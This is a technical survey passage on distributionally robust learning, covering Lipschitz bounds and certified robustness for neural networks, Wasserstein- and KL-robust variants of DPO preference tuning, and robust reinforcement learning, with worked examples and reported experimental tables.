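The usual upper bound is the product of the layers' norms. The first layer, with weights (1, 1), can stretch a distance by at most √2, and so can the second, with weights (1, −1). The ReLU units never stretch distances, so the bound is 2. This is twice the true constant because a change in x moves both hidden units equally, while the output responds most when they move in opposite directions.

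A gradient penalty instead measures the slope of h at the sample points, where the slope is zero. An adversarial search that moves each point by up to 0.2 also finds no increase in the loss, because the loss is flat over that range. The 1-Wasserstein adversary with the same radius can raise the expected loss by moving a tenth of the mass from −1 to 1, since the radius limits only the average distance moved, which is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

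| Method, at radius 0.2 | Amount added to the training loss | Bounds the worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.4 | yes |
| True Lipschitz constant | 0.2 | yes |
| Exact worst case | 0.1 | yes, exactly |
| Adversarial search around each point | 0 | no |
| Gradient at the sample points | 0 | no |

Training on a lower estimate makes this worse, because the learner can reduce the estimate by moving the steep part of the loss to points where nobody measures it. Measuring at more points helps. For example, a single unlabelled input at 0.2 would be enough to detect the slope of 1.

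Another approach, adversarially robust kernel smoothing by Zhu and colleagues, replaces the loss h with a function above it. The new loss at a sample point x is the largest value of h(u) k(u, x) over all points u, where k is, for example, a Gaussian kernel, so high losses far from x count for less. With a kernel of width 1, the point at −1 gets a loss of 0.17 instead of 0, because the maximum lies on the slope between 0 and 1. A very narrow kernel brings back ordinary training, and a very wide one leads to minimizing the largest possible loss. If losses are non-negative, the new loss is never below the original, provided the true maximum over u is found. For a deep network, gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak, and the computed value is then again an underestimate.

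### How far the product of norms overshoots

Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks, with 20 units per layer, on a function of two inputs, where a grid search can find the steepest slope almost exactly. They also computed an improved bound by taking the layers in neighbouring pairs and searching for the pattern of active and inactive units that amplifies the input most. In the two-layer example above, this method gives exactly 1.

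| Layers | Product of norms | Improved bound | Lower estimate from the data | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 10.0 | 17.1 |

As the network grows from 4 to 10 layers, the steepest slope less than triples, while the product grows almost 600-fold. The errors multiply because each layer's strongest output direction rarely matches the direction to which the next layer is most sensitive. Scaman and Virmaux show that, in an idealized case with random directions, each activation layer makes the product too large by a factor of about π. Five linear layers have four activation layers between them, so in that case the product is about 100 times too large.

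The lower estimates look much better in this table, but the data had only two dimensions and 15,000 points. In an image space, data points are too sparse to cover the regions where the function is steep.

For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the product is 36 million and the improved method gives 5.5 million. At a radius of 0.14 in the network's input units, the product would add about 7 million to the cross-entropy, which is useless as a bound. The smaller figure is not strictly guaranteed to be a bound, because Scaman and Virmaux search greedily over patterns of units and keep only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. Trying every pattern is feasible only for layers of up to about 20 units.

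Semidefinite programming gives tighter upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant by treating all the layers together, but the programs get very large. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) split the matrix condition on the whole network into one condition per layer and project each onto random low-dimensional subspaces. They report better Lipschitz bounds and running times on datasets up to ImageNet. But a matrix condition that holds on a random subspace can fail in other directions, so a strict guarantee would require checking the full condition after training.

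### Kernel norms for deep networks

Bietti and colleagues use a network's RKHS norm to connect upper and lower substitutes for the penalty. Under their kernel, this norm is at least the Lipschitz constant and at most an increasing function of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch its input. Gradient penalties and adversarial searches estimate the RKHS norm from below.

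This is the norm of the model, not the loss, so an upper bound on it gives a penalty for a Wasserstein ball, through the Lipschitz constant, but not for an MMD ball.

Their first experiments concerned small datasets. With 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and random flips and crops of those images, an 11-layer network reached these accuracies on clean test images:

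| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No regularization | 50.7 |
| Adversarial training | 51.3 |
| Cap on spectral norms | 54.1 |
| Gradient penalty on the loss | 55.2 |
| Gradient penalty and cap together | 55.3 |

Bietti and colleagues tuned each method on another 10,000 labelled images, ten times as many as in the training set, so the gains show what is possible with good tuning. They also trained networks on small protein-classification tasks, tuning each method on 51 tasks and averaging its score over 51 others. When they added no artificial sequences, a cap combined with an adversarial penalty had the highest average score, 0.63, compared with 0.43 for ordinary weight decay.

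The methods ranked differently under adversarial attack. Bietti and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of bounded Euclidean length, found by 40 steps of gradient search. Capping spectral norms alone did not produce robust networks. Adversarial training did better where clean accuracy was high, and adding a spectral norm cap helped further.

As the training perturbations grew, the lower estimate of the norm from adversarial search fell, while the product of spectral norms, which bounds the norm from above, rose. Adversarial training can thus make a network flatter near the training images and, judging by any computable bound, steeper elsewhere. The local flatness was enough to resist attacks on many test images, but the larger upper bound makes the certificate worse.

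Bietti and colleagues also prove a bound on the error on new data under attack. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is the share of training points with a margin below γ + 2ε‖f‖, plus ‖f‖/(γ√n), for any γ > 0. Computing a valid value for it requires an upper bound on ‖f‖. Their margin plots use the lower estimate instead, so they are useful for comparing models but do not certify any model's error under attack.

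### Kernel classifiers with a capped slope

In 2020, Cranko and colleagues avoided the difficulty of computing a neural network's Lipschitz constant by training kernel classifiers instead. If gⱼ is the partial derivative of f in the j-th input, the reproducing property gives gⱼ(x) = ⟨gⱼ, k(x, ·)⟩, where k(x, ·) has norm 1. Allowing any function of norm 1 in place of k(x, ·) can only increase the largest possible gradient norm, and its square becomes the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩. This eigenvalue is therefore an upper bound on the squared Lipschitz constant, and in their comparison it was much tighter than the bound from the RKHS norm. Capping it is a convex constraint, so training remains a convex problem.

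Part of the matrix is estimated from sampled points. For a Gaussian kernel, roughly 1/*a*² samples keep the error below *a* with high probability, almost regardless of dimension. The experiments used a faster method that repeatedly searches for the input where the learned function is steepest and adds it to the sample. The theory of this faster method was left open, so the guarantee does not cover the classifiers tested.

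The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. The baselines were Parseval networks, which keep their weight matrices close to orthogonal so that the product of norms stays small. These had three hidden layers of 1,024 units, with either ReLU or an activation that sorts pairs of values. The attack took 100 gradient steps from a random start, and the change to each input was limited to a Euclidean length of 1 to 6, or to 0.1 to 0.6 per coordinate.

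The Gaussian-kernel classifier kept the highest accuracy on all three datasets under both kinds of attack. A classifier with a five-layer kernel only matched the ReLU Parseval network. Cranko and colleagues checked that the attacks had not failed simply because they lacked a useful gradient. Larger perturbations succeeded more often, and unlimited ones drove accuracy very low.

For CIFAR-10, the inputs were 512 features from a separately trained network, and the attacks changed those features instead of the pixels, so the result does not apply to attacks on images. The Lipschitz limits were also loose. For Euclidean attacks, every method had a limit of 100, so certifying a prediction against a perturbation of length 1 requires the top score to lead by at least 141. The experiment measured accuracy under particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower it.

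### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

If every layer has norm 1, the product of norms is 1 and the guarantee costs nothing to compute. The difficulty is to keep such a network expressive. In the two-layer example, dividing the ReLU network by 2 would bring the product down to 1, but the slope would shrink to 0.5. The same ramp can also be written with absolute values:

h(x) = ( |x| − |x − 1| + 1 ) / 2.

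The norms of the layers are now √2 and 1/√2, so their product equals the true constant of 1. The absolute value preserves a number's size, whereas ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build large image classifiers on this principle. Their weight matrices are orthogonal and so preserve distances, and part of each layer's output passes through an absolute value. The network mixes information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of its features sideways, up or down. Hu and colleagues prove that, if the image wraps around at its edges, such shifts are the only single-channel convolutions that preserve distances, apart from a change of sign. Each training step multiplies a weight matrix by a matrix that is only approximately orthogonal, so error accumulates, and a correction at the end of every epoch removes it.

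A two-class classifier f with Lipschitz constant K gives the same answer at every point within |f(x)|/K of x. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which this distance is at least the chosen radius. The table gives the results of the largest LipNeXt model for each dataset. The radii are Euclidean lengths, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Parameters | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Certified at 0.14 (%) | Certified at 0.42 (%) |
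|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 |

These radii are small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of length 0.14 changes each colour value by less than 1/255 of its range. On the full ImageNet dataset, a model with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0 per cent accuracy on clean images and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at radius 0.14. A second model, trained for radius 1, reached 41.0 per cent on clean images and 22.4 per cent certified at radius 1, where the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had certified 14.2 per cent.

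Making the model larger did not by itself improve certified accuracy on small datasets. Without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5 to 85.0 per cent but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 45.9 to 43.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting, and training on images from a diffusion model corrected it.

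The same property bounds the worst-case risk. If a network's vector of scores has Lipschitz constant 1, a 1-Wasserstein shift of the inputs by 0.14 can raise its expected cross-entropy by at most √2 × 0.14 ≈ 0.2. This limit is the same for every such network, so training minimizes the loss within this class without a penalty. However, the scale of the scores reintroduces the trade-off. *LiST* (2026) points out that dividing the scores by a temperature before computing the loss is the same as dividing the Lipschitz constant by that temperature. A low temperature makes it easier to fit the training data but loosens the bound on the loss.

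Certified networks are hard to compare with adversarially trained ones because researchers usually report different numbers for them. *LiST* explains that certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under any particular attack. Suppose that one network certifies 56 per cent of images and another keeps 70 per cent accuracy under attack at the same radius. Their true robust accuracies could be 75 per cent and 60 per cent respectively. A fair comparison needs the accuracy of both networks under the same attack, along with any certificates available for each. The main results for LipNeXt compare it only with other Lipschitz-certified networks, so they do not show how much accuracy is lost relative to adversarial training in order to obtain the certificate. Bietti and colleagues tested both approaches under the same attack, and adversarial training did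 better, but their capped networks were far less developed than LipNeXt.

### Tuning language models on preferences

Developers often tune a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the preferred one marked. People's preferences differ between regions and change over time, so the training pairs may not represent later users. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common tuning method, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by minimizing the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Tuning changes the log-probability of each response, and the margin m is the change for the preferred response minus the change for the rejected one, multiplied by a constant β.

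Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the average loss with the worst case over an order-2 Wasserstein ball. They cannot compute this worst case for a language model, so their algorithm (WDPO) adds the radius times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss at the training pairs to the average loss. This is the small-radius penalty derived earlier, and it is not an upper bound on the worst-case increase in loss. Pairs that the model ranks in the labelled order by a wide margin contribute less to the penalty, because the slope of the logistic loss falls in magnitude from 0.5 at margin 0 to 0.12 at margin 2 and 0.007 at margin 5.

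The approximation holds when the radius shrinks like 1/√n. This suits sampling error, but a difference between two groups of users does not shrink as the training set grows. Responses are also sequences of discrete tokens, so taking the gradient requires a continuous representation, and a small step in that representation may not correspond to any text. The algorithm as printed treats each data point as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. A change in preferences would swap the two responses, but small changes to the data point do not.

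Their other algorithm, KLDPO, uses a Kullback–Leibler ball and only reweights the training pairs, giving each a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ). For the earlier sample with losses 0, 0, 1 and 3, τ = 1 gives the worst point 81 per cent of the weight. In the experiments, τ was as low as 0.005. By the printed formula, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's then gets about 22,000 times its weight, so a few pairs may dominate each update. Reweighting can give a minority preference more influence, but only if the training data contain it.

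Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters for the exact worst case converge at the rate n^(−1/4) for both kinds of ball, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for ordinary DPO. They do not know whether the slower rate is unavoidable. The theorem assumes a model that is linear in fixed features, and it does not cover the gradient penalty or the networks in the experiments.

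The first experiment tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences that mixed two reward scores, one for fear and one for anger, with most of the weight on fear. As the test preferences moved towards anger, ordinary DPO got much worse while both robust versions stayed stable. The second experiment tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of qualities such as truthfulness and complexity, then scored it on five measures, three of them absent from training. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five. Reward models produced the preferences in both experiments, so the shifts were artificial and no human judged the results.

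The third experiment used six standard benchmarks. The table shows three of them, which test instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and multistep reasoning (MUSR). Where there were several settings, it shows the one with the best IFEval score.

| Model size | Method | IFEval | MATH | MUSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | DPO, stopped early | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 1 billion | WDPO | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
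| 1 billion | KLDPO | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion | WDPO | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 3 billion | KLDPO | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 8 billion | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 8 billion | KLDPO | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The gains are largest for KLDPO, which has no penalty on the steepness of the loss. WDPO improves instruction following by less and hardly changes the other scores, and Xu and colleagues did not run it on the largest model because of the computation it requires. The largest DPO model scores 0.03 in mathematics, which suggests that part of KLDPO's lead may come from damaging existing abilities less, but the comparison does not include the models before tuning. The benchmarks also do not measure a shift in preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the robustness the ball is meant to provide.

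Total variation is a more natural distance for swapped preferences, since its radius can be the share of pairs that may change. Xu and colleagues report that Debmalya Mandal and colleagues developed a total variation version of DPO in 2025, with guarantees that optimizing the loss converges. As in logistic regression, if every margin lies between −M and M, an adversary who may reassign a share r of the pairs adds at most rM to the average loss, which is 0.2 when r = 0.05 and M = 4. Without a limit on the margins, a learner has to restrict the adversary to the pairs in the sample to keep the penalty finite.

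### Reinforcement learning

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares robust preference tuning with robust control, where the uncertainty is about how the environment responds to actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent collects rewards by following a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a policy is the expected total reward, with rewards t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1.

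Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate one transition model from each episode of experience. A transition model gives the probability of each next state after each action. Their reference distribution puts equal mass on these models, and the adversary chooses another distribution over models within a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius α. Because the agent maximizes value, the penalty is subtracted:

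worst-case value ≥ average value − αL, with L = βγR/(1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward and β is a constant. L is an upper bound on how fast the value can change with the transition model, so the guarantee survives. It is a very cautious bound, though. With β = R = 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can have a value above 10, but L is 90. A radius of 0.11 is enough to wipe out the largest possible value.

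L is also the same for every policy, so subtracting αL lowers all the values equally and does not change which policy is chosen. Derman and Mannor prove that each policy and state has a smaller constant, which could change the ranking of policies, but the theorem gives no formula for it. They extend the result to values that are linear in a set of features, again with a constant that depends on the policy.

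The guarantee for new data uses the covering principle, with a radius that shrinks with the sample size n like n^(−1/m), where m is the number of states times the number of actions. For 10 states and 4 actions, halving the radius takes 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as much data.
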